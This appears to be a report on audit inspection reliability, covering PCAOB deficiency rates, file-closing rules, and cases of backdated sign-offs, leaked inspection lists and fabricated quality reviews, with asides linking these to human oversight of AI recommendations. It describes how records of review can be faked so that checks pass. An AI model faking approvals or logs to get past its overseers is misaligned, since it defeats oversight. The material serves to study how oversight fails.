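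An audit firm has 30 days to contest a draft inspection report with the PCAOB, which can revise it. After the PCAOB issues the final report, the firm has up to 30 days to ask the SEC to review the findings before they become public. In 2026, the PCAOB updated an earlier inspection report after an SEC decision on such a request.

Kramer suspected from the dates on the reports that challenges had succeeded. A year earlier, all four reports had carried the same date. This time Deloitte's and KPMG's were dated 21 May, PwC's 12 June and EY's 22 July. Kramer thinks the most plausible reason for the gap is that the board or the SEC intervened, and that it was more likely the board. An SEC review would normally have left a redacted report on the PCAOB's website in the meantime, and Kramer found none.

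The report dates are weak evidence that anyone removed findings, because a challenge can delay a report without succeeding. Deloitte's report was among the earliest, yet its deficiency rate was as low as EY's. Kramer acknowledges that Deloitte and KPMG may also have made challenges that the board resolved more quickly. If so, the dates don't help show which firms gained from a challenge.

Kramer acknowledges that the theory "requires piling one speculation on top of another", but finds it even more speculative to attribute the whole result to huge improvements at four firms at once. The law keeps the drafts and the firms' objections confidential, so Kramer suggests that companies' audit committees, the board members who deal with the auditor, ask their auditors what changed between the draft and the final report; Congress could ask the regulators.

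EY and Deloitte say that their audits got better. According to Cohn (2026), in *EY reports improved audit quality*, EY's latest annual report on audit quality showed its biggest improvement ever in inspection findings. EY attributed the improvement to a $1 billion investment in technology and staff, including wider use of AI, more training and a redesign of work so that teams concentrate on the hardest judgments. Deloitte credited continuous improvement and an approach that combines AI with its auditors' judgment. Both firms have an interest in these explanations, and the size of EY's investment doesn't show which change prevented which deficiency.

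The PCAOB's *Staff Update on 2024 Inspection Activities* (2025) gave a more specific explanation for the previous year's smaller fall. It listed more in-person work, more training for junior auditors, stronger central offices for audit quality, and new programs to increase supervision and review. The firms had introduced many of these changes in 2023, so the benefits could well have continued into the audits that inspectors read in 2025. The PCAOB also credited its own pressure on the firms, which makes it an interested party too.

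The PCAOB has not explained the 2025 results in the same way. Its August announcement (PCAOB, 2026) gave little more than the reports' dates, and Kramer found the lack of explanation strange. In October, after Kramer's article appeared, the staff published an update on the year's inspections, and the chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, said the board was still "working to identify the factors that produced these results".

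The strongest evidence of a real change is that inspectors saw it early. In September 2025, with inspections still under way, the acting chair, George Botic, told investors that preliminary results showed fewer Part I.A deficiencies than in 2024. Bloomberg Tax's *Major Audit Flaws Drop in Early Inspections From US Regulator* (2025) reports that Botic credited the firms' efforts over several years. Logothetis did not take office until February 2026, so the new board could not have started the fall, though it could have pushed the rate lower. But Botic gave no figures in that report, and political pressure on the PCAOB had begun before the new board arrived.

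The October figures, which Kramer did not have, are also evidence against special treatment for the Big Four. The rate fell by about three-fifths at those four firms and by about two-thirds at the non-network US firms that the PCAOB inspects every year. The non-network firms have much less political influence. A general loosening of standards could explain both declines, but it would fit poorly with the slight rise at the networks' foreign member firms.

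The rate would therefore probably have fallen in 2025 under any board. Without the drafts, it is impossible to judge whether an unchanged regulator would have arrived at 8% or something closer to 14%.

### What a rate mixes together

The argument about 8% is hard to settle because four things affect a deficiency rate: how well auditors worked, how well they recorded their work, which audits inspectors chose, and how strict the inspectors were. The PCAOB cautions in its report on BDO that results are "not necessarily comparable over time or among firms". Yet in March 2025 its then chair, Erica Williams, said the fall in deficiency rates from 2023 to 2024 demonstrated "real progress in protecting investors".

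BDO's results show how much the choice of audits can affect a firm's deficiency rate. In 2024, inspectors found deficiencies in 17 of the 22 audits they chose for risk (77%) but in only one of the other eight, for an overall rate of 60%. If they had drawn half their audits from each group and found deficiencies at the same rate within each group, the overall rate would have been about 45%, with no difference in the quality of BDO's work. Eight audits are too few to rely on, however, and in 2023 both groups had a deficiency rate of 86%.

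The rate also depends on how much of each audit inspectors read. If every area of an audit has the same chance *p* of containing a deficiency, independently of the others, an inspector who reads *k* areas has a 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k* chance of finding at least one. If *p* is 10%, reading three areas produces a deficiency rate of 27%, and reading two produces 19%. An inspectorate that lost staff and read fewer areas could therefore report a lower deficiency rate even if the audits were the same.

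BDO's deficiency rate fell from 86% to 34% over the three years to 2025, and there is little sign that this came from changes in the mix of audits inspectors selected or the areas they examined. In each year, they chose 22 audits for risk and six at random. They examined the five most frequently inspected areas a total of 49 times in 2023, 48 in 2024 and 46 in 2025. Inspectors may have picked easier audits within the risky group. If they didn't, the fall must come from changes in the firm's work, its records or the inspectors' standards.

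Strictness is harder to measure because inspectors often have to judge whether evidence was "sufficient". BDO clearly should have tested the payroll data in some way. In another case, the firm had asked management about its spending forecasts, evaluated one component of them and compared some of them with later forecasts. Inspectors decided that this was not enough. A more lenient inspector might have accepted it, and the audit would then have counted as clean because it had no other Part I.A deficiency.

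A deficiency rate reflects both the quality of a firm's audits and the quality of its records, and the two are hard to separate. When the PCAOB writes that a firm "did not perform procedures", it may mean that nobody did the work or that the firm could not prove that somebody did. A firm can therefore lower its rate by auditing better or by documenting the same audits more fully.

A deficiency rate also doesn't measure how bad an audit was, since an audit with one deficiency counts the same as an audit with ten. BDO's rate may understate how much its audits changed. The PCAOB cited its standards 151 times in Part I.A of the firm's 2023 report, 82 times in 2024 and 27 times in 2025, a steeper fall than in the share of deficient audits.

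In *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026), the Center for Audit Quality, the audit firms' trade body, welcomes the 2025 results as meaningful progress but warns against using them to rank firms. It adds that only one of the 312 audits inspected at the six largest firms led to a restatement.

Future rates may be even harder to compare with past ones. Logothetis wants inspectors to look more at each firm's quality control system and less at deficiencies in individual audits. According to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Chair Pledges to Modernize Inspections Program* (2026), Logothetis also wants them to use firms' internal assessments to identify risky clients, which could allow the PCAOB to inspect more audits. This would give firms some indirect influence over which audits inspectors review. In August 2026 the PCAOB was still discussing the changes with an outside advisory group.

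Even a consistent deficiency rate would measure supervision only indirectly. An engagement partner and a quality reviewer should have approved each of BDO's ten deficient audits before the firm issued its audit report, so both of them missed or accepted each deficiency. But the PCAOB cites the standard most directly related to each failure, which is usually the standard for the test that the team did badly. In Part I.A of its inspection reports on BDO, it cited the supervision standard, AS 1201, five times in 2023, six times in 2024 and not once in 2025. It did not cite the standard for engagement quality reviews there in any of those years.

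## Audit files altered or completed after the fact

Inspectors usually open an audit file months after the firm issued its report. The file is good evidence of how the audit went only if nobody has rewritten it since. Auditors sometimes have honest reasons to add to a file late, so the PCAOB allows additions after its deadline for completing the file but requires auditors to label them.

### When a file must close

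AS 1215, the PCAOB's documentation standard, sets two deadlines. The audit team must finish its tests, and supervisors their reviews, by the report release date, when the auditor allows the client to use the audit report. The firm must assemble the final file by the documentation completion date. Between the two dates, staff may still put the papers in order.

This gap could last up to 45 days until the PCAOB voted in 2024 to cut it to 14. The PCAOB said a shorter gap would leave less opportunity to alter files improperly and could let inspections begin sooner.

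The 14-day limit is already in force for the largest firms. Those that issued audit reports for more than 100 public companies in 2024 must meet it for financial years beginning on or after 15 December 2024. For a client whose financial year is the calendar year, the limit first applies to the audit of its 2025 accounts, which the firm would normally have finished in early 2026. Smaller firms have a year longer, so most of their files will first close under the new limit in early 2027. The PCAOB has also amended AS 1215 with effect from 15 December 2026, but those amendments do not change the deadline. The board's current agenda, in its *Standard-Setting, Research, Rulemaking, and Related Activities*, includes no project to change it again.

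Investors supported the shorter deadline when the PCAOB proposed it, and some wanted only two days, according to the Center for Audit Quality's *Comment Letter Analysis* (2023). Academics who commented opposed it because of the cost to firms that were not already filing that quickly. Neither view shows whether auditors do better work when they file sooner. Even if firms that file quickly had fewer deficiencies, good management might explain both, in which case a deadline would not improve a badly run firm.

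Once a file has closed, nobody may delete anything from it. Auditors may add documents, but they must record the date they added each one, who prepared it and why they added it. An inspector who finds a note dated May in a file that closed in March can then see that the auditor wrote it late, and can ask what prompted it.

### Late records and invented work

Suppose the partner in the earlier factory example had the unrecorded discussion with the junior in February and notices the gap in May, after the file has closed. The partner can comply with the rule by adding a note that describes the discussion, carries the May date and explains the delay. If the partner dates the note February instead, the date is false, though the discussion is real. If the partner writes that February note about a discussion that never happened, the whole note is false.

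The backdated note and the invented one could have identical wording. If the computer's records show that the partner typed the note in May, an inspector will know that the date is false, but not whether the discussion took place. To find that out, the inspector needs evidence from February, such as an email in which the partner questioned the junior's figure.

Similar reasoning applies under AS 1215 when auditors discover a gap in a closed file. They must determine whether the team did the missing work, and an oral explanation alone is not enough to prove that it did. If they can prove it, they may add a labelled record of the work. Otherwise, they must follow a separate standard on omitted procedures.

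A false date matters even when the work was real, because it can hide that the auditor finished the work after issuing the report. Investors would then have relied on an opinion that lacked some of its support when the firm issued it. Documentation written after the work is also likely to be less accurate than documentation written at the time, according to the Canadian standard quoted in CPA Ontario's *Settlement Agreement* with Deloitte.

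A deadline for closing the audit file doesn't stop an auditor from inventing a review before then. The SEC found that the firm BF Borgers had done this.

### KPMG and the leaked inspection lists

The PCAOB found deficiencies in 23 of the 50 KPMG audits it inspected in 2013, or 46%, up from 34% the year before. KPMG made improving its inspection results a priority and hired a PCAOB official who had worked on the team that inspected its audits. He took confidential documents with him. The SEC's *In the Matter of KPMG LLP* (2019), a settlement order in which KPMG admitted the facts, describes these events in detail.

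The documents included the list of KPMG audits that the PCAOB planned to inspect in 2015, the parts of each audit it would examine, and its criteria for choosing audits. The former official started at KPMG in May 2015 and within days shared the list with senior partners in the national office, which ran the firm's quality control. At that point the PCAOB had told KPMG about fewer than half of that year's inspections.

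The partners do not appear to have changed any workpapers that year. KPMG had already locked all but two of the files, and its policy allowed staff to edit a locked file only in special circumstances.

The former official also told some engagement partners why the PCAOB had chosen their audits, so that the partners could tailor their answers to inspectors. KPMG's training materials stressed the "best first answer", and its national office believed that good answers significantly affected whether inspectors found deficiencies. Locking the files had protected the documents, but not the interviews that inspectors use to interpret them. KPMG also gave the PCAOB's selection criteria to a consultant it had hired to predict which audits inspectors would choose in 2016.

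In February 2016, SEC staff told KPMG's leaders that they had significant concerns about the quality of its audits. On 28 March, a PCAOB inspector phoned a former colleague who had moved to KPMG and read out the names of 13 KPMG clients that the board planned to inspect. This time the list arrived while staff could still edit the audit files. KPMG had already issued its audit reports on these companies, but the 45 days allowed for completing the files had not run out.

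Seven of the 13 were banks in a program that KPMG had set up to improve its auditing of loan losses. A bank must estimate how much of its lending it will never get back, and inspectors had often criticised the way KPMG audited these estimates. Over the next few weeks, national office staff reviewed the seven banks' workpapers and suggested revisions, and the audit teams decided which ones to make. To disguise the purpose of the review, a senior partner wrote to the engagement partners for all 35 banks in the program, saying the office needed more information to complete the program.

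The inspections went very well. Unlike in earlier years, inspectors made no comments on KPMG's auditing of general loan-loss estimates. The PCAOB even singled out two of the revised bank audits and wanted to learn why they were so good. One of the partners involved began to worry that if the leaks stopped and the deficiencies returned the following year, KPMG would find it hard to explain why.

After the scheme came to light, the PCAOB inspected ten other banks as replacements and found deficiencies in the auditing of loan losses at six of them. The comparison is not exact, because these were different banks and the inspectors had reason to be stricter. Luck is an unlikely explanation, though. Suppose that inspectors had examined loan losses at all seven of the original banks, and that the six deficient audits could have been any of the 17. The chance that all six would be among the ten replacements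 is

C(10, 6) / C(17, 6) = 210 / 12,376 ≈ 1.7%,

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* audits from *n*.

The SEC concluded that the revisions had substantially improved KPMG's results. Its order does not establish whether the audit teams were recording work they had done or inventing it. Even if every revision was true, the inspectors were grading files that people with inside knowledge had prepared for them, which made the files unreliable evidence about KPMG's other bank audits.

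KPMG had a leaked list in both 2015 and 2016 but revised files only in 2016, when they were still open. This is some evidence that early locking prevents tampering, but it isn't conclusive, because the firm was also under more pressure from the SEC in 2016. A 14-day limit would have closed every file whose audit report came out before 14 March 2016. That probably covers most of the banks, since the largest US companies must publish their accounts within 60 days of the end of the year. KPMG now locks its electronic files within two business days of issuing a report.

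Even a two-day limit would not have helped in 2017, when the leaks came while the audits were still under way. In January KPMG obtained a preliminary list of that year's inspections and assigned extra national office staff to two of the audits on it. The head of the national office, who knew about the list, was the engagement quality reviewer on one of these audits. In February the same inspector supplied what appeared to be the final list, which named 47 companies.

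With that much warning, KPMG could have improved the audits as well as the files. Investors in the 47 companies might have benefited, but the PCAOB would have learned little from the inspections about audits that were not on the list.

The scheme ended because a KPMG partner, warned that inspectors would look at one of her audits, suspected that the firm had confidential information. Her concerns reached KPMG's management, which reported the matter to the PCAOB before anyone had changed the relevant workpapers. Nothing in the order indicates that inspectors had noticed anything wrong with the 2016 files.

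KPMG's training records were unreliable too. Auditors had to pass online tests, and until November 2015 each test's web address contained the pass mark. Some auditors lowered the mark by editing the address, and some of these passed with fewer than 25% of their answers correct. Twenty-eight did this at least four times. Many others, including partners who led audits, shared answers. An inspector at the housing office who accepted a certificate as proof of a caseworker's competence could be misled in the same way.

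### Deloitte Canada and the computer clocks

Until November 2016, Deloitte's audit software let its Canadian staff choose the date on a sign-off and sign off on someone else's behalf. Deloitte's global network removed both features after the PCAOB found that someone outside Canada had improperly altered archived audit documents. From then on, the software took the date from the clock on the user's computer, which users could still change.

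Some staff in Deloitte's Canadian national office saw the problem at the time. They looked for a way to prevent or detect clock changes and concluded that none was available. They also considered explicitly telling auditors not to change the clocks, but decided against it because a warning might spread the idea.

The firm's other messages were unclear. In October 2016 the national office told audit partners on a conference call that backdating was no longer allowed. The script focused on files that firms had altered for inspections, and some partners understood the ban to cover only archived workpapers. The next version of the firm's documentation guide also left out an earlier instruction to use the actual date of each sign-off.

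According to CPA Ontario, the province's professional body for accountants, at least 35 of its members went on to backdate sign-offs on more than 930 workpapers in 39 audits by changing their clocks. They included students, managers, engagement partners and engagement quality reviewers. More than half of the identified backdating took place after Deloitte had issued the audit report, and made the sign-off appear to predate the report.

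An inspector reading one of these files would have seen reviews that appeared to have been finished on time. The new software may have made the false dates more convincing, because an inspector who knew about it would have assumed that auditors could no longer choose the dates.

Two Deloitte partners in Ontario learned of the backdating in early 2017. They told their own teams that it was unacceptable but did not tell the firm's leaders. The leaders heard of it only in February 2018, when an audit partner raised a concern about an office in another province. The next month Deloitte blocked staff from changing the date on their computers, but at least one partner continued to backdate sign-offs until May.

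Deloitte hired outside lawyers to investigate. Over more than a year, the investigation covered about 83,000 emails and 100 interviews. It also used event logs, which automatically record changes on a computer, such as a new clock setting. The logs went back six months at most, so they missed roughly the first ten months of backdating. Six months is also the minimum time the AI Act requires deployers to keep logs.

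Investigators found most of the backdating through the emails instead. This way, they could catch only auditors who had written about the backdating or whose colleagues had. CPA Ontario's own investigators later identified 35 people, ten more than Deloitte had reported.

Deloitte accepted that its staff had broken firm policy but concluded that they had "tried to do the right thing but in the wrong way". In interviews, the auditors said they had chosen earlier dates to show more accurately when they did the work. Deloitte also relied on how long each auditor had kept the clock wrong, reasoning that a short time was enough to sign a workpaper but not to do any substantial work on it.

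CPA Ontario disputed this reasoning. Some clocks had been wrong for up to two hours, which is long enough for real audit work. An auditor could also have worked for hours with the clock set correctly, then turned it back just long enough to sign. The log would show only a brief change even though the work was late.

The auditors' explanation was also doubtful. CPA Ontario's investigators found that in many cases the chosen date was not the day the auditor had finished the work. Some auditors had picked a date to match a colleague's sign-off. The auditors could have signed honestly, using the current date and adding a note saying when they had done the work, but they told investigators that they had backdated partly to avoid this inconvenience.

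Deloitte reported that the backdating had not compromised its audits and that it saw no reason to withdraw any audit report. But in 731 of the 930 cases, its reviewers had not rated how important the sign-off was to the audit. Deloitte also never told the lead partners on seven of the 39 audits about the problem, although they knew those audits best. CPA Ontario decided that nobody could now determine the full extent of the backdating or its effect on the audits. The case therefore proves that auditors falsified dates, but not how many reviews were late or inadequate.

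Deloitte admitted to CPA Ontario that its quality controls had failed, and agreed to pay a C$900,000 fine and C$695,000 in costs. It had earlier paid the PCAOB a US$350,000 penalty without admitting or denying the board's findings.

### Heber Maughan

Dozens of people knew about the backdating at Deloitte, and several senior partners knew about KPMG's lists. An auditor acting alone can also alter files, with much less risk that a colleague will object. In February 2025 the PCAOB (2025) permanently barred the audit partner Heber Maughan from working with any firm registered with it. Maughan agreed to the order without admitting or denying the findings.

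According to the PCAOB, Maughan created and changed workpapers for a total of five audits before giving them to inspectors in 2020 and 2023. He did this several months after the files should have closed, and some of the sign-off dates he entered suggested that he had prepared the workpapers during the original audits.

The PCAOB's enforcement staff then opened an investigation. Maughan gave them the same five altered files and altered documents from three more audits. The documents from those three audits included newly created workpapers and changes he had made more than two years after the deadline. The PCAOB fined him $10,000 and said it would have imposed $75,000 if he could have afforded it.

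The PCAOB did not explain in its announcement how its staff discovered the alterations. The investigation concerned the two inspections, so inspectors may have noticed something suspicious in the files, but a tip could also have prompted it. The 2020 alterations evidently did not lead to sanctions in time to prevent the same conduct in 2023.

A shorter deadline makes a violation like this easier to prove, though it would not have stopped Maughan, who ignored the longer one. Once investigators show that someone changed a closed file without labelling the change, they do not have to work out what the person intended.

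### How the alterations came to light

PCAOB inspectors do catch some alterations themselves. On the October 2016 call, Deloitte's national office told its partners about firms that had created documents shortly before or during an inspection, backdated them and handed them over without disclosing when they were made. Inspectors had uncovered the evidence, and the PCAOB had punished the firms. The CPA Ontario settlement, which describes the call, does not name the firms or explain how the inspectors found out.

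| Case | Records altered | Time of the alterations | Source of the discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| KPMG | Workpapers for bank audits on a leaked inspection list | Spring 2016, after the audit reports but before the files closed | A partner inside the firm, during a later leak in 2017 |
| Deloitte Canada | Sign-off dates on more than 930 workpapers in 39 audits | November 2016 to May 2018, more than half after the audit report | A partner inside the firm; emails and event logs then showed part of the extent |
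| Heber Maughan | Workpapers and sign-off dates in eight audits | From several months to more than two years after the files should have closed | Not disclosed in the PCAOB's announcement |
| Firms described on Deloitte's call | New documents with false dates | Shortly before or during PCAOB inspections | PCAOB inspectors |

The table includes only alterations that somebody detected, so it can't show how often auditors alter files or what share of alterations inspectors catch. The KPMG revisions nearly went undetected, since they had already passed inspection when a different leak exposed the scheme.

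The table may also exaggerate the role of insiders. KPMG and Deloitte are large firms where many people could have learned of the misconduct and reported it. At a very small firm, there may be nobody to report it, and an inspection may be the only realistic way to discover it.

An inspector can probably find an alteration more easily if it was made after the file closed. If a firm keeps a reliable copy of each file as it closes, an inspector can compare that copy with the current version and look for unlabelled changes. In 2016, Deloitte's network announced a check of this kind to identify undocumented changes in archived files before an inspector receives them. The comparison would have revealed nothing at KPMG, where staff revised the files before they closed, so the final copies already contained the changes. Similarly, a tamper-evident log of AI approvals would not expose entries that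 were false from the start.

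## BF Borgers: reviews that were signed but never done

BF Borgers was a small audit firm in Lakewood, Colorado, but in 2023 it had the eighth-highest number of publicly traded clients of any US audit firm, only nine fewer than BDO, according to *Trump Media's accounting firm has a 100% deficiency rate* (Beyoud, White and Iacone, 2024). About 84% of those clients had shares that traded outside the large stock exchanges.

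The SEC shut down BF Borgers in May 2024 after finding that its files recorded reviews nobody had done. It is the closest audit case to the hypothetical caseworker who approves every recommendation without reading it. PCAOB inspectors had examined the firm's work three years earlier, so we can compare what they saw in the files with what investigators later found.

### What the inspectors reported

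PCAOB inspectors read parts of ten audits, mostly of 2020 accounts, for *2021 Inspection B F Borgers CPA PC* (2022). All ten had more than one Part I.A deficiency. Across all firms inspected that year, 34% of inspected audits had at least one.

Many of the failures were basic. In one audit, the firm tested revenue only by comparing it with the previous year's figure and with the client's own information system. In another, it did nothing to check that customers really owed the client the money it had recorded. In a third, staff did or reviewed a significant amount of the work only after the firm had released its audit report.

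In all ten files, inspectors found too little documentation for an experienced auditor to understand everything the quality reviewer had done. In each file, the reviewer had also missed a deficiency in an area that the audit team itself had marked as a significant risk.

The firm's quality reviewers all signed workpapers through one shared account, which left the initials "DA" no matter who had read the document. Other people, including engagement partners, could use the account too, so a partner could have signed as the independent reviewer of their own audit. The inspectors reported that this was possible, but not that anyone had done it.

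The PCAOB's inspectors also counted how many audits each person was responsible for. The firm grew from 80 public company clients in 2019 to 168 in 2021, while the number of people leading audits rose from three to four. One engagement partner was responsible for 147 audits. Two quality reviewers, one with 103 audits and the other with 74, covered about 96% of the firm's public company audits, and the PCAOB doubted that either knew enough to do the job. It suggested that the growth and the resulting workload might have caused some of the deficiencies. The firm sent no written response to the draft report.

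### What the SEC found

The SEC (2024) charged the firm and its owner, Benjamin Borgers, with fraud on 3 May 2024. It found that staff, on Borgers's instructions, had copied workpapers from earlier work for the same client and changed only the dates. A copied workpaper could convincingly describe a test that nobody had carried out on the new accounts. Audit teams should also hold planning meetings to discuss the client's business and where errors are likely, but the files regularly recorded meetings that had never taken place. According to a summary of the SEC's order on the legal site Mondaq, Borgers did not hold a planning meeting for any of the firm's audits.

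The sign-offs were false as well. Hamilton & Associates Law Group's *SEC permanently bans BF Borgers and its owner Benjamin Borgers* reports that BF Borgers' audit software allowed each person to sign a workpaper electronically, but that Borgers gave one staff member several usernames. That person signed as the staff auditor, the engagement partner and the quality reviewer within seconds.

The SEC found that BF Borgers had obtained no quality review for at least 1,625 filings and disclosures between January 2021 and June 2023, at least 75% of the total. These included 336 annual reports and 1,039 quarterly reports by public companies. Borgers and the firm agreed to pay $14 million between them and accepted a permanent ban on practising before the SEC. They neither admitted nor denied the findings, and no court has ruled on them.

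### Comparing the two accounts

| What inspectors had in 2021 | How the PCAOB described it | What the SEC found in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Ten files with too little to show what the quality reviewer did | Inadequate documentation of the review | No quality review for at least 75% of filings |
| One shared account for all quality reviewers, open to engagement partners | No proper policy for documenting reviews | One person signing for auditor, partner and reviewer within seconds |
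| One partner with 147 audits, and reviewers with 103 and 74 | Too many clients for the firm's capacity | Inadequate supervision, and false records that the partner and reviewer had approved the work |
| One audit with much of the work done or reviewed after the report | Insufficient evidence when the firm issued its report | Workpapers copied from earlier work and given new dates |
| Failings similar to those of 2019 | Leaders who did not take enough responsibility | Copying as a regular practice |
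| No public finding about planning meetings | Nothing | Records of meetings that never happened |

The rows match subjects rather than particular audits because the SEC did not identify the ten audits that inspectors read. Some of the ten might have had a genuine quality review. If inspectors had picked them at random, and 75% of the firm's audits lacked a review, the chance that all ten had one would be 0.25¹⁰, or about one in a million. This is a rough estimate because inspectors chose audits for their risk and the 75% includes quarterly reports. Still, inspectors very probably read at least one audit with a false approval.

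The inspectors nevertheless described the quality reviewers as having reviewed the audits, but badly. They criticised the reviewers' knowledge, counted their assignments and listed the problems they had missed. The PCAOB did not conclude anywhere in its public report that a review had not taken place, that a sign-off was false or that staff had copied a workpaper.

Some of the files suggested poor work more than invented work. In one audit, the firm had asked its client's customers to confirm sales, and the auditors did not evaluate discrepancies in two of the replies. In another, the auditors had noted that some accounting entries lacked proper documents or an appropriate business purpose, but did not consider whether this raised the risk of fraud. Somebody had probably done these tests, because a forger has little reason to invent an awkward result and then ignore it, although staff could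 have copied the descriptions from an earlier file.

The late work in the third audit is also ambiguous. Anyone inventing a clean file would presumably have dated the work before the audit report, so the later dates suggest that the staff were either recording real work honestly or being careless.

Comparing the file with the client's previous one would have exposed copied text, and the exact times of the sign-offs would have shown one person approving in three roles. The PCAOB did not mention either check in its public report, but it did notice that the firm was repeating its 2019 failings in eleven areas, including revenue, estimates and quality review. Copying would explain some of that repetition, but so would a bad firm's failure to improve.

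### Whether the reviews were possible

An inspector can sometimes rule out careful review without opening a file, by dividing a reviewer's working hours by the number of cases. A full-time year is about 2,000 hours. For the partner with 147 audits,

2,000 / 147 ≈ 13.6 hours per audit.

That is less than two working days for all of an engagement partner's work on an audit. The same calculation gives 19 hours per audit for the quality reviewer who had 103 audits and 27 hours for the one who had 74, if they did nothing else all year.

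Even 13.6 hours overstates the time available for each audit, because most public companies also need a review of their accounts in each of the other three quarters. If all 147 clients did, the partner had 588 engagements a year and 3.4 hours for each. Even working 100 hours a week for 52 weeks, the partner would have had only 35 hours per audit and no time for the quarterly reviews. The PCAOB did not name this partner, but it was presumably Borgers, who typically served as engagement partner, according to *Audit Firm/Partner Fined for Repeated Violations of Rules* on the legal blog SEC Actions. Running the firm would also have taken some of his time.

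A capacity sum gives the most time a reviewer could have spent on an average case, but it can't establish how much time was needed. Many of BF Borgers's clients were very small, and a partner can delegate some reviewing to experienced staff. Thirteen hours might be enough for a company with hardly any transactions. It is much harder to believe that thirteen hours was enough on average across 147 companies, especially when the firm had so few senior people to delegate to.

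The calculation also requires information about the whole firm, because a partner's sign-off in one file looks the same whether that partner has five other audits or 146.

Other firms had extreme workloads too. Chris Vanover, a former PCAOB assistant director who now runs an audit advisory firm, described two at Marcum in Bloomberg Law's *BF Borgers Collapse Reveals Uncomfortable Truth About Accounting* (2024). In a 2023 disciplinary order, the PCAOB found that one Marcum partner oversaw 75 public company clients and one quality reviewer had 118. Assuming a 2,000-hour working year, the partner had about 27 hours per client and the reviewer had about 17. The Marcum reviewer had less time per client than either reviewer at BF Borgers.

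In a 2024 order against Withum, the PCAOB reported that a partner had a monthly utilisation rate of 220% and worked about 100 hours a week for two weeks in a row. Utilisation is the time someone spends on client work as a share of their normal hours. If a normal month is 160 hours, 220% is 352 hours, or nearly 12 hours a day with no days off.

Vanover treats the Marcum and Withum cases as examples of overwork and does not suggest that either firm invented reviews. A capacity calculation can therefore identify reviewers who had too little time, but it can't distinguish those who rushed their reviews from those who did none. Accurate time records might help. At Withum, the hours at least suggested that the partner was working. BF Borgers may have had no useful time records, since Canada's audit regulator later ordered it to adopt a tool for budgeting and tracking time on its Canadian audits.

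### From the inspection to the shutdown

| Date | Event | Public company clients |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | PCAOB inspection finds 8 of 9 audits deficient | 80 |
| 2021 | PCAOB inspection finds 10 of 10 deficient | 168 |
| 2022 | PCAOB inspection again finds every audit deficient | |
| 22 December 2022 | Date of the PCAOB's report on the 2021 inspection | |
| 28 November 2023 | Canadian regulator bans new Canadian clients | |
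| January 2024 | | 173 |
| 8 April 2024 | Canadian regulator expels the firm | |
| 3 May 2024 | SEC shuts down the firm's public company practice | |

If the inspectors finished their 2021 fieldwork by the end of that year, the shutdown came at least 28 months later. It came more than 16 months after the date of the PCAOB's report.

BF Borgers's client list more than doubled in the two years before its 2021 inspection, after inspectors had already found deficiencies in eight of nine audits. It then grew by only five clients between that inspection and January 2024. According to its *Non-Affiliated Firms Inspection Data*, the PCAOB did not inspect the firm in 2020, during the firm's fastest growth, probably because the firm did not yet have enough clients for annual inspections.

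Investors could learn little about the reviewers during this time. The counts of 147, 103 and 74 audits and the account of the shared sign-off were in Part II of the inspection report, which stays secret for at least 12 months. The PCAOB had published these details by April 2024, when Beyoud and colleagues reported on the partner with 147 audits.

The Canadian Public Accountability Board (CPAB) acted faster. The CPAB enforcement report describes a 2023 inspection of two BF Borgers files that produced 19 significant findings. Like the PCAOB, CPAB reported breaches of auditing standards and did not allege that anyone had invented work. But it required the firm to appoint an independent monitor and an outside quality reviewer, both acceptable to CPAB, and asked for proof, which the firm did not supply. The firm also took on a new client despite a ban on doing so and completed two audits without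 the approved reviewer. CPAB expelled it less than five months after imposing the first sanctions.

CPAB could do this without establishing whether the old reviews were real. It set conditions that the firm could not meet with another sign-off, then checked whether the firm had met them. Its problem was also smaller, since BF Borgers audited fewer than 50 Canadian companies.

Other warnings had little effect. In 2023 a professional association of accountants removed BF Borgers from its peer-review programme. It found the firm too deficient for training to fix, as quoted in Armstrong Teasdale's *Auditor Fraud Scandal Further Highlights Need to Properly Vet Audit Firms* (2024). The PCAOB had barred one of the firm's auditors in May 2022 over audits from 2015 to 2018, but the firm continued to operate.

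The SEC has not said publicly what prompted its investigation. Its announcement credits its own staff in Chicago and does not mention a referral from the PCAOB, though the PCAOB may have made one confidentially. A tip is also possible, because the staff who copied workpapers knew about the practice. The publicity around Trump Media, BF Borgers's best-known client, is a less likely cause, because that company began trading publicly in late March 2024, only weeks before the SEC announced a settlement covering more than 1,500 filings.

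### Slow enforcement or a missed fabrication

The inspectors deserve credit for identifying a very bad firm. They found that BF Borgers lacked evidence for its opinions in every audit they read. Its clients' investors needed to know that, whether the cause was fraud or incompetence. The inspectors also discovered the shared account and the impossible workload, which are good reasons to doubt that the quality reviews took place. On this view, inspection worked, and the damage continued because the PCAOB and the SEC took so long to act.

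The PCAOB was also slow in another case. In June 2025 it barred the auditor Michael Studer for falsifying workpaper sign-offs and failing to obtain a second review of an audit whose report was dated June 2019 (PCAOB, 2025). The case shows that the PCAOB's enforcement staff can prove that sign-offs are false, but it took them six years.

Yet delay doesn't explain why the PCAOB described the evidence as it did. The PCAOB called the shared account a failure to set policies for documenting reviews, which put the problem in a category where a slow response was normal. A firm with poor documentation and too many clients can use the months of secrecy to adopt the better policies and hire the staff it needs, but a firm that invents its reviews needs an immediate investigation.

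The inspectors may have suspected more than they wrote. The public version of their report omits parts of the full one, and inspection reports are not meant to make findings of fraud. No public evidence establishes that the inspectors made a confidential referral, but if they did, they had recognised the problem and the delay had another cause.

The inspectors also had reason to be cautious, because they could not tell from a 100% deficiency rate alone whether they were dealing with a sham or with a genuine firm that did very poor work. Withum's rate was 80% in 2022, according to Beyoud and colleagues. A firm where each audit has an 80% chance of being deficient would produce ten deficient audits out of ten about one time in nine.

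In March 2025, after BF Borgers had been shut down, the PCAOB sanctioned a former audit director of the firm over two audits of one company, as reported in Accounting Today's *PCAOB sanctions former BF Borgers partner*. The PCAOB found that she had obtained too little evidence in areas she had identified as significant risks, and that her audit reports described procedures nobody had performed. She neither admitted nor denied the findings.

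Both explanations are partly right. Enforcement was slow, and the inspectors, at least in public, mistook missing reviews for poor ones. That mistake matters more for AI oversight, because the inspectors caught BF Borgers mainly because its audit tests were weak. If its staff had tested each client's accounts competently, the audits might have had no Part I.A deficiencies, even if one person had entered the partner's and reviewer's approvals without either of them reading anything. The thin record of the quality review would still have been a Part I.B finding, but the firm could have avoided that too by inventing a page of reviewer's notes for each file.

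## Whether inspection findings predict restatements

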